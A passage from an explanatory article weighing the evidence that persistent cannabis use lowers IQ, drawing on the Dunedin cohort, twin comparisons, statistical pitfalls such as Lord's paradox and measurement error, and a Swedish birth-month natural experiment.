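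A simplified example shows how strong such a confounder would have to be. Suppose that children from poor homes lose 10 IQ points after leaving school and other children lose none. If 70% of persistent users and 30% of abstainers come from poor homes, the users' average will fall by 7 points and the abstainers' by 3, a difference of 4 points even if cannabis has no effect. This difference is the gap between the two shares multiplied by the loss (0.4 × 10), so with the same shares, children from poor homes would have to lose 16.5 points to produce the 6.6-point difference in Dunedin.

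The Dunedin researchers had the data to test this and replied at once. In *Teen cannabis use lowers IQ despite claims to the contrary*, Meier and colleagues reported that children from poorer homes had the same average IQ in adolescence as when they started school, so there was no temporary boost to lose. Social class also did not predict the change in IQ between adolescence and adulthood. Among children from middle-class families, those who started using cannabis in adolescence and persisted with it showed the same fall as in the original analysis.

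The finding that class did not predict IQ change is the strongest evidence against Røgeberg's model, because it uses the whole cohort and a confounder that doesn't affect the outcome cannot create a correlation. The middle-class comparison is weaker evidence because the group must have been very small. Only 23 people in the cohort had been dependent both before 18 and at three or more interviews, and many adolescent users came from somewhat poorer homes.

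Richie Poulton, the director of the Dunedin Study, said in Science Media Centre's *Teen cannabis IQ impact questioned* that the decline was no greater on the parts of the test most sensitive to education. The subtest results are compatible with this, since vocabulary scores fell sharply but scores in arithmetic, which people also learn at school, did not.

The statistician Annette Dobson told the Science Media Centre that the cohort was small, that the analysis assumed a straight-line relation between persistence and IQ change without testing it, and that nobody could yet say whether the original results were right. Dobson also suspected confounding by sex, because most heavy users were men. Poulton pointed out that the original analysis had adjusted for sex, and reported that a further check found no difference between men and women in how cannabis use related to IQ. StatsChat (2013), a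 New Zealand blog about statistics in the news, argued that social class could have explained the result but that the Dunedin data did not support this explanation.

### Personality and self-control

In *Cannabis, IQ and socio-economic status in the Dunedin data*, a blog post from March 2013, Røgeberg conceded that the expectation of different IQ trends in different classes had been wrong, "it now seems", and that the original article had too often used class as shorthand for a broader argument about traits such as ambition, self-control and interests. Children mostly live where their parents live and attend the local school, but adults choose their own work, friends and pastimes. An impulsive teenager may therefore move into less demanding surroundings with age, lose IQ because of them, and also smoke a lot of cannabis.

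This version does not depend on a difference between social classes, so the reanalyses did not address it. Røgeberg had some evidence that the groups differed in the relevant ways. One of the Dunedin researchers had described the cohort's cannabis-dependent 21-year-olds as having a history of antisocial behaviour from the age of three. Røgeberg also noticed that the difference in IQ change between the most persistent users and the abstainers was about twice as large among people with a high-school education or less as among the better educated (0.45 SD and 0.24 SD in the published averages). But only 12 of the most persistent users had continued beyond high school, so the gap between those two figures could easily be due to chance.

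*Personality may explain the association between cannabis use and neuropsychological impairment* (Daly, 2013) makes a related argument using data on 6,401 members of the British cohort born in 1958, who took an ability test at 11 and tests of memory and verbal fluency at 50. Among people of the same sex and childhood ability, those who had used cannabis did slightly better at 50. After Daly adjusted for five broad personality traits, this advantage shrank by two-thirds and was no longer distinguishable from zero. Openness to experience accounted for the reduction. Open people were more likely to try cannabis, and Daly suggests that they also sought out activities that kept their minds sharp.

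Daly had therefore found that openness could create a false correlation between cannabis and a change in ability, though this correlation was in the opposite direction to Dunedin's. For Dunedin, Daly proposed that low conscientiousness might lead to both dependence and poor test performance. The British data have limits too, because participants reported their cannabis use only once, at 42. They also completed the personality questionnaire as adults, so cannabis or a stimulating life might have influenced their openness.

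### The Dunedin cohort at 45

The cohort's next assessment, which ended in 2019 and included 94% of the surviving members, provided some of the information Røgeberg had asked for. *Long-Term Cannabis Use and Cognitive Reserves and Hippocampal Volume in Midlife* compares 86 long-term cannabis users with several other groups. The long-term users took cannabis at least weekly at 45, or were dependent on it, and had also reported weekly use at an earlier interview. The IQ figures cover slightly fewer people because some lacked a score.

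| Group at 45 | People | Childhood IQ | IQ at 45 | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term cannabis users | 84 | 99.3 | 93.8 | −5.5 (−7.4 to −3.6) |
| Never used cannabis | 196 | 101.4 | 102.1 | +0.7 (−0.7 to 2.0) |
| Long-term tobacco smokers | 75 | 93.0 | 91.5 | −1.5 (−3.8 to 0.8) |
| Long-term heavy drinkers | 57 | 99.3 | 98.8 | −0.5 (−2.8 to 1.8) |
| Recreational cannabis users | 65 | 105.1 | 101.6 | −3.5 (−5.8 to −1.2) |
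| Former heavy cannabis users | 59 | 97.6 | 94.3 | −3.3 (−6.7 to 0.0) |

The tobacco smokers are the most useful comparison for the argument about class and personality. On average, they came from poorer families than the long-term cannabis users and had slightly worse self-control as children. If poverty and poor self-control were enough to cause the fall in IQ, the smokers should have lost at least as much as the cannabis users. They lost 1.5 points, four fewer than the cannabis users, a difference that chance would produce about 2% of the time.

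The figures also show that social class could contribute little to the difference in IQ change. The long-term cannabis users' families were 0.44 SD below the never-users' families in social class. For that gap to account for the whole 6.2-point difference, each SD of social class would have to shift a person's IQ by 14 points between childhood and age 45.

The researchers estimated that each SD increase in the persistence of cannabis dependence was associated with a 0.16 SD fall in IQ. When they adjusted for persistent dependence on tobacco, alcohol and other drugs, the estimate dropped to 0.09. Adding childhood social class, childhood self-control and family history of addiction brought it to 0.10. The traits that Røgeberg and Daly had worried about made almost no difference, at least as far as the cohort's childhood measures captured them, while other drug use mattered more. Nearly two-thirds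 of the long-term cannabis users smoked tobacco daily, and 15% were dependent on another illicit drug, so it is difficult to say how much of the original 0.16 is due to cannabis.

These models did not include education. *Cannabis and Brain Health*, an editorial in the same journal, calls the link between persistent heavy use and impaired cognition robust, but also says that differences in schooling worth 3 to 6 IQ points could be large enough to explain the fall. It is still unclear whether poor schooling is a rival explanation or one of the ways cannabis does harm.

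The recreational users lost 3.5 IQ points, although they had never used cannabis weekly or been dependent on it and used it on only 6 to 51 days a year in midlife. The long-term users, who used it on a median of 300 days a year, lost only 2 points more, a difference that could be due to chance. If the damage were simply proportional to the amount used, we would expect a much wider gap. The recreational group had only 65 people, so its true loss could be as small as about one point. If the loss was larger than that, something other than cannabis probably contributed to it.

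The data at age 45 also fit less well with the idea that only adolescent users are vulnerable. Only 31% of the long-term users had used cannabis before 18. If only they had lost IQ, they would have had to lose more than 17 points on average to lower the group's mean by 5.5. People who started as adults probably lost some IQ too. Brain scans showed that long-term users had a smaller hippocampus, a structure important for memory, but its size did not statistically account for their lower scores, so the scans did not identify a mechanism.

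### Danish men over four decades

*Cannabis Use and Age‐Related Changes in Cognitive Function* (Høeg and colleagues, 2024), a much larger study, found the opposite of the Dunedin result. It retested 5,162 Danish men an average of 44 years after the army had tested them as conscripts. Their IQ scores had dropped by 6.2 points on average. (IQ scored against people of the same age would not normally fall with ageing, so the older men were presumably scored against the standard for young men.) The scores of the 39% who had ever used cannabis fell 1.5 points less than those of the others, or 1.3 points less after adjustment.

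With so many participants, chance is an unlikely explanation. The cannabis users also included more smokers, more heavy drinkers and more men with psychiatric diagnoses, all of which should have made them decline faster, but it is still hard to believe that cannabis protected them. Openness, which produced a false benefit in Daly's data, is a plausible explanation here too, since the users scored slightly higher even as conscripts. Selection may have contributed, because men whom drugs had badly harmed were probably less likely to return for a test in their sixties. Some of the men may also have been using cannabis when the army tested them. If this temporarily lowered their scores, their later decline would appear smaller.

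The Danish result is compatible with harm from heavy use. Men who tried cannabis a few times in the 1970s count as users, and they may greatly outnumber those who used it for decades. If 5% of users had smoked heavily for years and lost six IQ points each, the users' average would drop by only 0.3 points. A modest advantage among curious, well-educated experimenters would easily outweigh that drop.

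### Teenagers after a few years of use

Most studies that measured IQ before first use end in the teenage years. In the ALSPAC sample that Mokrysz and colleagues analysed, cannabis users scored 2.9 points lower at 15 than non-users with the same IQ at eight. When the researchers also adjusted for other differences between the groups, including the mother's cannabis use in pregnancy, the gap fell to 0.1 points.

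This is an example of a confounder acting between two tests. Adjusting for IQ at eight had already removed any stable difference in ability, but the future users' IQ then fell relative to their peers' for reasons that the other variables could account for. The adjustment for cigarettes may also have removed some effect of cannabis. Mokrysz and colleagues conclude that modest use by 15 probably does not lower IQ, but they accept that decades of dependence might, and they do not regard their finding as a refutation of the Dunedin study.

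The 2021 meta-analysis *Intelligence quotient decline following frequent or dependent cannabis use in youth* estimates that frequent or dependent users declined by 0.132 SD, or about 2 IQ points, relative to controls. Users declined relative to controls in all seven cohorts, and chance would very rarely produce such a difference in a sample this large. Most of the decline seemed to be in verbal IQ.

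A two-point loss is too small for a doctor or teacher to notice in one person, and the researchers do not consider it clinically significant. But participants in six of the cohorts took their last test in adolescence, often after only a few years of use. The most persistent users in the Dunedin study lost nearly three times as much over two decades. This could mean harm accumulates, or that the other differences between users and non-users had longer to take effect.

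The slower improvement that Wade and colleagues found among young American cannabis users would also appear as a falling IQ. Their data come from the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study, which is larger than the seven pooled cohorts combined and has tested its members repeatedly since they were nine or ten. The timing fits harm from the drug, but it would fit equally well if teenagers take up cannabis around the time they are losing interest in school. If the future users did start with higher scores, some of their slower progress may also be just a return towards the average.

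### Change scores and baseline adjustment

The return towards the average that researchers should expect depends on how they compare the groups. With two test scores per person, they can compare change scores, or they can use baseline adjustment, which compares the later scores of people who had the same earlier score. When the groups start at different levels, the two methods can give different answers from the same data, a puzzle that statisticians call Lord's paradox.

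Suppose future cannabis users have an average IQ of 95 in childhood and non-users average 100, cannabis has no effect on IQ, and each group has the same average in adulthood as in childhood. The average change is zero in each group, so change scores correctly show no effect.

Suppose also that childhood and adult scores correlate at 0.7 within each group and have the same spread. A person who scored above or below the group's average in childhood will then tend to keep only 70% of that distance as an adult. Baseline adjustment compares, for example, a user and a non-user who both scored 97.5:

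user's expected adult IQ = 95 + 0.7 × 2.5 = 96.75

non-user's expected adult IQ = 100 − 0.7 × 2.5 = 98.25

The user was above the average for users and drifts down towards it, while the non-user was below the average for non-users and drifts up. Baseline adjustment therefore finds users 1.5 points lower, although the drug has done nothing. The same error appears at any other childhood score, and its size follows a simple rule:

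false gap = initial gap × (1 − correlation) = 5 × 0.3 = 1.5

In other circumstances, change scores mislead. A school might test all its pupils once and move those with low scores into a separate class, where they meet older cannabis users and start smoking. Some of these pupils scored low only because they slept badly or guessed unluckily, and they would do better on a second test. If the two classes start 5 points apart, the correlation is again 0.7 and cannabis has no effect, the gap should shrink to 3.5 points. Change scores would then make the cannabis users appear to gain 1.5 points on the others, while baseline adjustment would correctly show no effect. If cannabis did cause harm, this apparent gain could hide a real loss of up to the same size.

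The choice between change scores and baseline adjustment depends on what would have happened to the initial IQ gap if nobody had used cannabis. Change scores are right if the gap would have stayed the same, as when genes or a lasting disadvantage at home keep one group behind. Baseline adjustment is right if the gap would have shrunk in line with the correlation between the two tests, as it does when the earlier score, including the part due to luck, determines who is exposed. In a randomised experiment the groups differ at the start only by chance, so both methods are unbiased. Neither method removes bias from a confounder that acts between the tests.

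For children who take up cannabis, the truth probably lies between these cases. Few teenagers learn their IQ score, so it is unlikely to influence them directly, which favours change scores. But a bad year at school could lower a child's score and also push the child towards older smokers, and the score might later partly recover, which would favour baseline adjustment. Baseline adjustment will estimate more harm than change scores do when users start with lower scores than non-users, as in E-Risk, and less harm when users start higher, as they seem to have done in ABCD.

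The choice between change scores and baseline adjustment barely affects Dunedin's main comparison. The most persistently dependent users and the never-users started within 0.2 IQ points of each other, so with a correlation of 0.7 both methods put the difference at about 6.6 points. Meier and colleagues used change scores for IQ. For memory and other tests that they gave only at age 38, they adjusted for childhood IQ, so a cannabis user who already had a poor memory but an ordinary IQ as a child would look as if cannabis had harmed them.

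The comparison with tobacco smokers at 45 is more sensitive, because the smokers had a childhood IQ of 93.0, more than six points below the long-term cannabis users. The last two rows assume that childhood and adult scores are related in the same way in both groups.

| Method | Cannabis users compared with tobacco smokers |
|---|---|
| IQ at 45 alone | 2.3 points higher |
| Change scores | 4.0 points lower |
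| Baseline adjustment, correlation of 0.7 | 2.1 points lower |
| Baseline adjustment, correlation of 0.85 | 3.1 points lower |

The higher correlation is probably closer to the truth, because the childhood figure averages tests at three ages, which largely cancels out good and bad luck. The smokers' scores also moved further from the cohort's average with age, whereas under baseline adjustment they would be expected to move back towards it. Unless smoking itself lowered their scores, this suggests that their early disadvantage was lasting and that the cannabis users' extra loss was closer to four points than two.

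## What comparisons of twins show

A twin is a much closer match for a cannabis user than Dunedin's tobacco smokers were. Twins are the same age and usually grow up in the same home, so comparing twins who differ in cannabis use controls for many of the other differences between heavy users and other people. In most of these comparisons, the IQ gap between users and non-users largely disappears. This is good evidence that family background produces most of the gap. It is weaker evidence that cannabis does no harm, because few of the twins used it heavily for long.

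### How the comparison works

A twin's IQ is a sum of influences:

IQ of twin A = shared background + A's genes + effect of A's cannabis use + A's own experiences

IQ of twin B = shared background + B's genes + effect of B's cannabis use + B's own experiences

Subtracting one line from the other removes the twins' shared background, such as their parents' income and neighbourhood, even if nobody measured it. An ordinary regression can adjust only for what the researchers recorded.

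Identical twins develop from a single fertilised egg and share essentially all their genes, so comparing them also controls for genes. Fraternal twins develop from two eggs and, like other full siblings, share on average half of the genes that vary between people. One fraternal twin can therefore inherit a stronger tendency than the other towards both low test scores and drug use.

Comparing twins doesn't control for experiences that only one of them had, such as a head injury, a bad teacher or a friend who sells cannabis. It doesn't rule out reverse causation either. If the lower-scoring twin in each pair is more likely to start using cannabis, the users will score below their co-twins at 18 even if the drug doesn't lower IQ. Twin studies therefore need IQ tests from before first use as much as other cohort studies do.

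Only pairs in which the twins differ in their drug use, known as discordant pairs, contribute to the result. A study of thousands of twins may contain very few such pairs.

### The E-Risk twins

Of the 977 complete twin pairs in E-Risk, 908 had no twin who was dependent on cannabis at age 18, 57 had one, and 12 had two. Dependence runs strongly in families. If one twin was dependent, the other had about a 30% chance of being dependent too, compared with 4% for the sample as a whole.

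Meier and colleagues compared the dependent twins first with everyone else and then with their own co-twins. The margins of error in the table are calculated from the published t statistics, and the last is approximate because of rounding.

| Age at test | Gap in the full sample | Dependent twin in the 57 pairs | Other twin | Gap within pairs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5.2 | 94.3 | 93.5 | +0.8 (−3.1 to 4.7) |
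| 12 | −5.6 | 94.0 | 95.5 | −1.5 (−5.3 to 2.3) |
| 18 | −7.3 | 92.9 | 94.3 | −1.5 (−5.0 to 2.1) |
| Change from 12 to 18 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −1.2 | +0.05 (about −4.5 to 4.5) |

In the full sample, children who later became dependent users were already 5.2 IQ points behind at age five. The gap widened by 1.7 points between 12 and 18, which could easily be chance (p = 0.20). Within the 57 pairs, the dependent twins were slightly ahead at five, slightly behind at 12 and 18, and lost no more IQ than their co-twins.

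Both twins in these pairs scored below average. The twins who were not dependent scored five to seven points lower than non-dependent teenagers in general. Meier and colleagues conclude that something about these families lowered both twins' scores and made dependence more likely.

However, low IQ itself could produce a similar pattern. Suppose that family background affects drug use only through IQ, so that a child's own low score is what leads to dependence. The co-twins of dependent teenagers would still tend to have low scores, because twins have similar IQs. The spread of the differences in these pairs implies that the twins' scores at 12 correlated at roughly 0.55. At that age, we would then expect:

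co-twin's shortfall = 0.55 × 5.6 = 3.1 points

gap within the pair = 5.6 − 3.1 = 2.5 points

The observed gap at age 12 was 1.5 points, with a margin of error of nearly four points either way, so it fits both explanations. The result at age five slightly favours family background, since the twins who later became dependent scored higher than their co-twins, but 57 pairs are too few to show which explanation is right.

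Frequency of cannabis use provides a better test than dependence, because many more pairs of twins differed in it. Across the full sample, the association between IQ at 12 and frequency of use at 18 was −0.11. If a child's own IQ were responsible, the association within pairs should be about as strong, because twins resembled each other in cannabis use about as much as they did in IQ. It was instead +0.03, with an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.09, so the twin who later used more cannabis had, if anything, scored slightly higher at 12. For ordinary differences in use, family background explains the early IQ gap much better than reverse causation does. Tutoring that raised one child's score would probably do little to keep that child from using cannabis.

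The evidence on harm from the drug is less decisive. The interval for IQ change in the 57 pairs excludes a loss as large as the one in Dunedin's most persistent users, but it includes the two-point loss that the 2021 meta-analysis estimated. A study would need about ten times as many discordant pairs to detect a two-point loss reliably. The data on frequency of use are also inconclusive. Its association with IQ change was −0.05 in the full sample and −0.02 within pairs, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

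Meier and colleagues also gave the twins six tests of attention and working memory at 18. In the full sample, dependent teenagers did worse on four of them, but within the discordant pairs, the dependent twin did not do detectably worse on any. When the researchers compared twins by frequency of use, the heavier user did slightly worse on one test, which involved recalling a sequence of positions in reverse (p = 0.036). If the six tests were independent and there were no real effects, at least one result that strong would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

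The E-Risk and Dunedin findings are compatible, although *How adolescent cannabis use reshapes the developing brain*, a 2026 systematic review, presents twin studies as a challenge to the view that cannabis caused the IQ decline in Dunedin. Meier and colleagues point out that Dunedin members who were dependent at 18 but not at later interviews showed no fall in IQ either. The E-Risk twins had used cannabis for a few years at most, so their results cannot show the effect of twenty years of dependence.

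### American twins

*Impact of adolescent marijuana use on intelligence* (Jackson, Isen and colleagues, 2016) reports on 789 twins from California and 2,277 from Minnesota. The twins took IQ tests between ages 9 and 12, before any cannabis use, and again between 17 and 20. Users fell behind non-users on crystallised intelligence, the part of IQ that depends on acquired knowledge. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the decline was in vocabulary and general information.

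But users did not decline significantly more than their abstinent co-twins. Scientific American's *Marijuana May Not Lower Your IQ* reports that the abstinent twins' scores fell too, which should not have happened if cannabis had caused the decline. Jackson and colleagues also found no sign that people who used more cannabis lost more IQ.

The last of these findings is the least convincing. Drogriporter's *Dose of Science* (2016) points out that the researchers divided the twins into those who had never used cannabis, used it fewer than 30 times, used it more than 30 times, or used it daily for at least six months. Someone who had smoked 50 times could therefore be in the same group as someone who had smoked 170 times. The most demanding comparison, between twins who had never used cannabis and co-twins who had used it more than 30 times, included only 47 pairs. It found no significant difference,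 but with so few pairs it could easily have missed a loss of two or three points.

Ross and colleagues (2020) studied 856 twins, most of whom used cannabis only occasionally, according to a summary by NORML, a group that campaigns for legalisation (*Study Finds "Little Support" for Cannabis Impacting Cognitive Abilities*, 2019). Users did worse on cognitive tests, but most of the associations became negligible once the researchers accounted for other drug use. Few associations remained when twins were compared with their co-twins, but those who used cannabis more often than their co-twins at 17 had lower general ability and weaker executive function (the skills used to plan and control one's actions) at 23. This could be a chance result among many comparisons, but it is in the direction we would expect if cannabis harmed cognition.

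In *Associations between adolescent cannabis use and young-adult functioning*, Schaefer, Hamdi and colleagues (2021) followed 3,762 Minnesota twins into their twenties. They combined several interviews into an index of each twin's cannabis use up to about age 17. The index differed between the twins in 364 identical pairs, far more such pairs than in the earlier studies. Each figure below is the difference in the outcome, in SDs, per additional SD of cannabis use.

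| Outcome | All twins | Within identical pairs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | −0.11 | −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.05) |
| School grades at 17 | −0.24 | −0.13 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Academic motivation at 17 | −0.27 | −0.16 (−0.25 to −0.08) |
| Education completed | −0.22 | −0.15 (−0.23 to −0.06) |
| Occupational status | −0.16 | −0.11 (−0.21 to −0.01) |
| Income | −0.06 | −0.06 (−0.11 to −0.01) |

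In the sample as a whole, heavier cannabis users did worse on only one of four cognitive tests, vocabulary, and most of that association disappeared within identical pairs. The associations with school and work were more persistent. Within identical pairs, the twin who used more cannabis tended to get worse grades, leave education earlier and earn less.

Schaefer and colleagues also tested for reverse causation. Children who were doing badly at school at 11 went on to use more cannabis, but nearly all of these associations disappeared when identical twins were compared with each other. The E-Risk study had found the same pattern for IQ and cannabis frequency. When Schaefer and colleagues adjusted for how the twins were doing at 11, the twin who used more cannabis still had lower grades and motivation at 17.

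If cannabis shortens education, it should lower IQ a little, because schooling raises IQ. An SD of education is perhaps two years, so 0.15 SD is about four months. At 1 to 5 IQ points per year of schooling, the expected loss would be 0.3 to 1.5 points, or 0.02 to 0.10 SD. The vocabulary estimate of −0.04 is consistent with a loss of this size, but also with no loss. The twin data therefore don't rule out that cannabis slightly lowers IQ by shortening education.

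Zellers, Alexander and colleagues (2024), in *Limited Psychological and Social Effects of Lifetime Cannabis Use Frequency*, followed 4,078 twins from Minnesota and Colorado to ages between 25 and 49. Lifetime cannabis use was associated with nearly all of the 22 outcomes they examined. When they compared twins within pairs, it remained associated with only three outcomes, none of which was cognitive ability: symptoms of cannabis use disorder, tobacco use and use of other illegal drugs.

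Income was not among them either, but its within-pair estimate of −0.03 was in the same direction as the −0.06 found by Schaefer and colleagues, with a p-value of 0.04. Zellers and colleagues required a p-value below 0.001 because they were testing so many outcomes. The earlier results for income and occupation would also have failed that test. Education was not one of the 22 outcomes. The Minnesota samples also appear to overlap, so these studies are not fully independent.

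### Heavier and longer use

The twins in Zellers and colleagues' study used cannabis on average nine days in every 180, and at least half hardly used it. When twins did differ in their use, the difference was often small. On Schaefer and colleagues' 0-to-5 index, discordant pairs were 0.69 points apart on average, and even a full point could be the difference between using cannabis less than once a month and using it one to three times a month. Comparing twins who differ so little is unlikely to reveal a harm that takes years of heavy use to develop.

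Ellingson, Ross and colleagues (2021) sought out heavier users for *Familial factors may not explain the effect of moderate-to-heavy cannabis use*. They recruited teenagers through drug treatment programmes, alternative schools and probation departments in Denver and San Diego, along with their siblings, 1,192 people in all. At 17, participants used cannabis on about eight days a month on average, compared with one or two in the main twin studies.

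Ellingson and colleagues did find differences within families in verbal memory, which they measured by asking people to recall a list of words after a delay. At about age 24, siblings who had started using cannabis monthly at least two years before their brother or sister scored 0.40 SD lower. The researchers measured IQ only at 17, and it had no significant association with cannabis use within families.

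This is the best evidence from a family comparison that cannabis does some cognitive harm, but it has several weaknesses. Most participants were ordinary siblings, not identical twins, and typically more than two years apart in age. Only the San Diego participants took the memory test, and they first took it at about 17, when most had already used cannabis. Ellingson and colleagues acknowledge that poor memory may have come before the cannabis use, or that some participants may still have been feeling the effects of recent use when they were tested.

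An older study of men who had stopped using cannabis regularly makes recent use a more plausible explanation. In *Neuropsychological consequences of regular marijuana use*, Lyons, Bar and colleagues (2004) tested 54 pairs of identical twins who had served in the US military during the Vietnam War era. One twin in each pair had used cannabis at least weekly for a year or more, and the other had used it no more than five times. They took the tests at an average age of 46, nearly 20 years after the users' regular use ended.

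The former users had an average IQ of 107.98 and their co-twins 108.13. The margin of error is about two points, much smaller than in E-Risk, so a large lasting loss is unlikely. The twins were not tested as children, but identical twins probably started with similar scores. Lyons and colleagues also found no detectable difference in memory, although they used the same kind of word-list test on which Ellingson and colleagues found a deficit. Among many measures, the former users did significantly worse only on arranging blocks to match a pattern.

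Nearly half of these men had used cannabis on more than 500 days, and about a quarter on more than 1,000. But Dunedin's long-term users were taking it on a median of 300 days a year at age 45, and at that rate they would pass 1,000 days in under four years. Lyons and colleagues also excluded pairs in which either twin regularly used another illegal drug or had suffered alcohol withdrawal. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of cannabis, but it may have removed the men who were doing worst. Nobody has compared a large number of twin pairs in which one twin used cannabis almost daily for decades and the other did not.

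### Why one twin uses cannabis and the other does not

Identical twins share their genes and their home, so whatever leads only one of them to cannabis must be something they do not share, and it may also affect test scores or schoolwork. In Schaefer and colleagues' data, the largest difference in school life between twins who used more and less cannabis was that the heavier user had many more friends who got into trouble. Those friends could have supplied the cannabis and also discouraged schoolwork, in which case cannabis might have had little to do with the lower grades. Adjusting for differences in drinking, smoking and disruptive behaviour barely changed the results for education and income, but Schaefer and colleagues did not adjust for friends.

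Comparisons of twins can also miss harm. Parents who notice that one twin is struggling may pay for a tutor or treatment, which could raise that twin's scores and hide a real loss. In E-Risk, the co-twin of a dependent user could also have been a user. If daily use lowered one twin's IQ by three points and weekly use lowered the other's by one, the comparison would show a loss of only two points.

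Twins also influence each other. One may introduce the other to cannabis, or one twin's addiction may disrupt the household enough to affect the other's schoolwork. Such disruption could help explain why scores also fell among the abstinent twins in Jackson and colleagues' study, but it seems unlikely to explain much because most of the users in that study were not addicted.

*A prospective co-twin control analysis of internalizing and externalizing pathways*, a 2026 study of Minnesota twins, reverses the usual comparison by testing whether the twin with more emotional or behavioural problems later develops more problems with alcohol, nicotine or cannabis. The study does not examine IQ, but studies like it can help identify what makes twins differ in the first place.

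### Errors in reported drug use

Twin comparisons are unusually sensitive to errors in measuring drug use. Suppose teenagers' reports have a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variance in their answers reflects real differences in use and the rest is error. In a comparison of unrelated people, a real effect would then appear 80% as large as it is. It would appear even smaller in a comparison of twins if each twin's errors are independent. Twins tend to use similar amounts, so subtracting one twin's answer from the other's removes much of the real variation but none of the error.

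In E-Risk, twins' reports of how often they used cannabis correlated at 0.55. If the variance of one twin's answers is 1, then:

variance of the difference between twins = 2 × (1 − 0.55) = 0.90

part of it due to error = 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.40

reliability of the difference = (0.90 − 0.40) ÷ 0.90 = 0.56

The general formula is:

reliability of the difference = (reliability − twin correlation) ÷ (1 − twin correlation)

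A real loss of two IQ points would therefore look like a loss of 1.1 points. The problem is worse for pairs who are more alike, as identical twins usually are. With a twin correlation of 0.7, the reliability of the difference falls to 0.33. Increasing the reliability of the reports from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise that to 0.67, which is a good reason to combine several interviews, as Schaefer and colleagues did.

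Error of this kind shrinks an effect but does not reduce it to zero. Correcting for it makes little difference to an estimate that is already close to zero, such as the one for IQ change in E-Risk, but it also widens the interval. With a reliability of 0.56, Schaefer and colleagues' vocabulary estimate changes from −0.04 to −0.07, with an interval from −0.21 to 0.09. The lower limit is equivalent to a loss of about three IQ points for each SD of cannabis use, so a modest loss remains possible.

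The school results help show how much of the shrinkage comes from error. If cannabis caused all of an association, error alone would shrink the within-pair figure to about 0.7 times the figure for all twins (0.56 ÷ 0.8). For education, the ratio was 0.68, so the association could be due entirely to cannabis or to something else that differs between twins. For vocabulary, the ratio was 0.36, which suggests that family background contributed. But error alone could also explain the vocabulary result, because it would have left an estimate of about −0.08, which is well inside the published interval.

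Measurement error is less of a problem for the E-Risk evidence against reverse causation. If the short IQ test had a reliability of 0.85, errors in both measures would weaken the expected association within twin pairs from −0.11 to about −0.09. The observed association was +0.03, and its interval did not extend below −0.03.

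## What natural experiments and genetic studies show

Twin comparisons don't explain why one twin did worse at school, or smoked more cannabis, than the other. Researchers can't assign grades or cannabis use at random, but natural experiments sometimes come close. Children born late in the year get lower grades than their older classmates, and for several months in 2011 and 2012 the cannabis shops in a Dutch city turned away students of certain nationalities. Studies of these two cases suggest that doing badly at school makes serious drug abuse more likely, and that access to cannabis lowers students' grades in the short run. Inherited genetic differences can also serve as natural experiments, but the genetic studies so far are too imprecise to add much.

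### How an instrument works

Researchers call an accident of this kind an instrument. It has to meet three conditions:

- It changes the supposed cause.
- It has no causes in common with the outcome.
- It affects the outcome only by changing the supposed cause.

Suppose a school holds a lottery for extra tutoring, and the winners' grades rise by 0.2 SD. Years later, 3.8% of the winners and 4% of the losers have a drug problem, a difference of 0.2 percentage points. The effect of grades on drug problems is then a simple division:

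effect of the cause = instrument's effect on the outcome ÷ instrument's effect on the cause

−0.2 points ÷ 0.2 SD = −1 percentage point per SD of grades

Troubled homes cannot distort this figure, because they are equally common among winners and losers. But suppose the tutors also ran a football club, which by itself lowered the winners' rate of drug problems by 0.1 points. Half of the difference would then be due to grades, and the true effect would be −0.5 points per SD. Dividing by 0.2 magnifies any such side effect fivefold, and an instrument that shifts the cause less would magnify it more.

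Researchers can measure how much an instrument changes the supposed cause. They cannot prove that it meets the other two conditions, although they can look for signs that it doesn't.

### Month of birth and school grades

Swedish school classes follow the calendar year, so a child born in December is nearly a year younger than a classmate born in January. Children born later in the year are typically less developed and do worse academically (VCU News, 2018). In *Academic Achievement and Drug Abuse Risk Assessed Using Instrumental Variable Analysis* (2018), Kendler, Ohlsson and colleagues used month of birth as an instrument for school grades at 16. They followed 934,462 Swedes born between 1971 and 1982 for an average of 19 years, and identified drug abuse from national medical, criminal and pharmacy registers.

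| Comparison | Hazard ratio for drug abuse per SD of lower grades (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.33 (2.30 to 2.35) |
| Month of birth as instrument | 2.04 (1.75 to 2.33) |
| The same, adjusted for parents' education | 1.92 (1.67 to 2.22) |
| Identical twins with different grades, estimated by a model | 1.79 (1.64 to 1.92) |

If these estimates are right, confounding explains less than a third of the association. (Hazard ratios multiply, so the comparison uses their logarithms, and the logarithm of 1.79 is 69% of the logarithm of 2.33.) This is the strongest evidence that early school performance affects later drug abuse, and the best available test of reverse causation if we define that to include trouble at school as well as low IQ.

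The instrument itself is very weak in everyday terms. Each later month of birth lowered grades by 0.0225 SD, so birth month accounts for only about 0.6% of the variation in grades. A hazard ratio of 2.04 per SD therefore corresponds to a tiny monthly difference in drug abuse:

one month: 0.0225 × ln 2.04 = 0.016, or about 1.6% more drug abuse

eleven months: 11 × 0.016 = 0.176, or about 19% more

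Only a very large register could detect a difference like this. The ratio of 2.04 also relies on a lot of extrapolation, since even eleven months shift grades by only a quarter of an SD.

The twin estimate also draws on data from siblings and cousins, which is much of the reason its interval is narrow. Kendler and colleagues had 1,623 pairs of identical twins with different grades. If 3 to 4% of such people develop a registered drug problem, those pairs would contain only about 100 to 130 cases, so the researchers fitted a genetic model to the twins together with 154,295 pairs of siblings and 263,222 pairs of cousins. If shared genes and upbringing produce part of an association, it should weaken as the relatives being compared become closer, and the model uses this trend to estimate what remains in identical twins.

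Schaefer and colleagues had found almost no evidence in Minnesota that the identical twin who did worse at school at 11 went on to use more cannabis. The Swedish results may differ partly because they concern a more serious outcome, and partly because grades were recorded at 16. Some pupils already use drugs by that age, and their grades may have dropped as a result, which would inflate the Swedish twin estimate. Comparisons by month of birth avoid this problem because drug use cannot affect when someone was born.

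### Other routes from birth month to drug abuse

The Swedish result is much weaker evidence about low IQ than about doing badly at school, because IQ scores are adjusted for age and school grades are not. A December child and a January classmate can therefore have the same IQ but different grades.

A youth service deciding whether to pay for tutors may find evidence about the effect of grades more useful than evidence about the effect of IQ. However, Swedish schools graded pupils relative to one another until 1997. If ranking low in class leads some teenagers to drugs, tutoring could help individual pupils, but raising everyone's achievement would not change the ranking.

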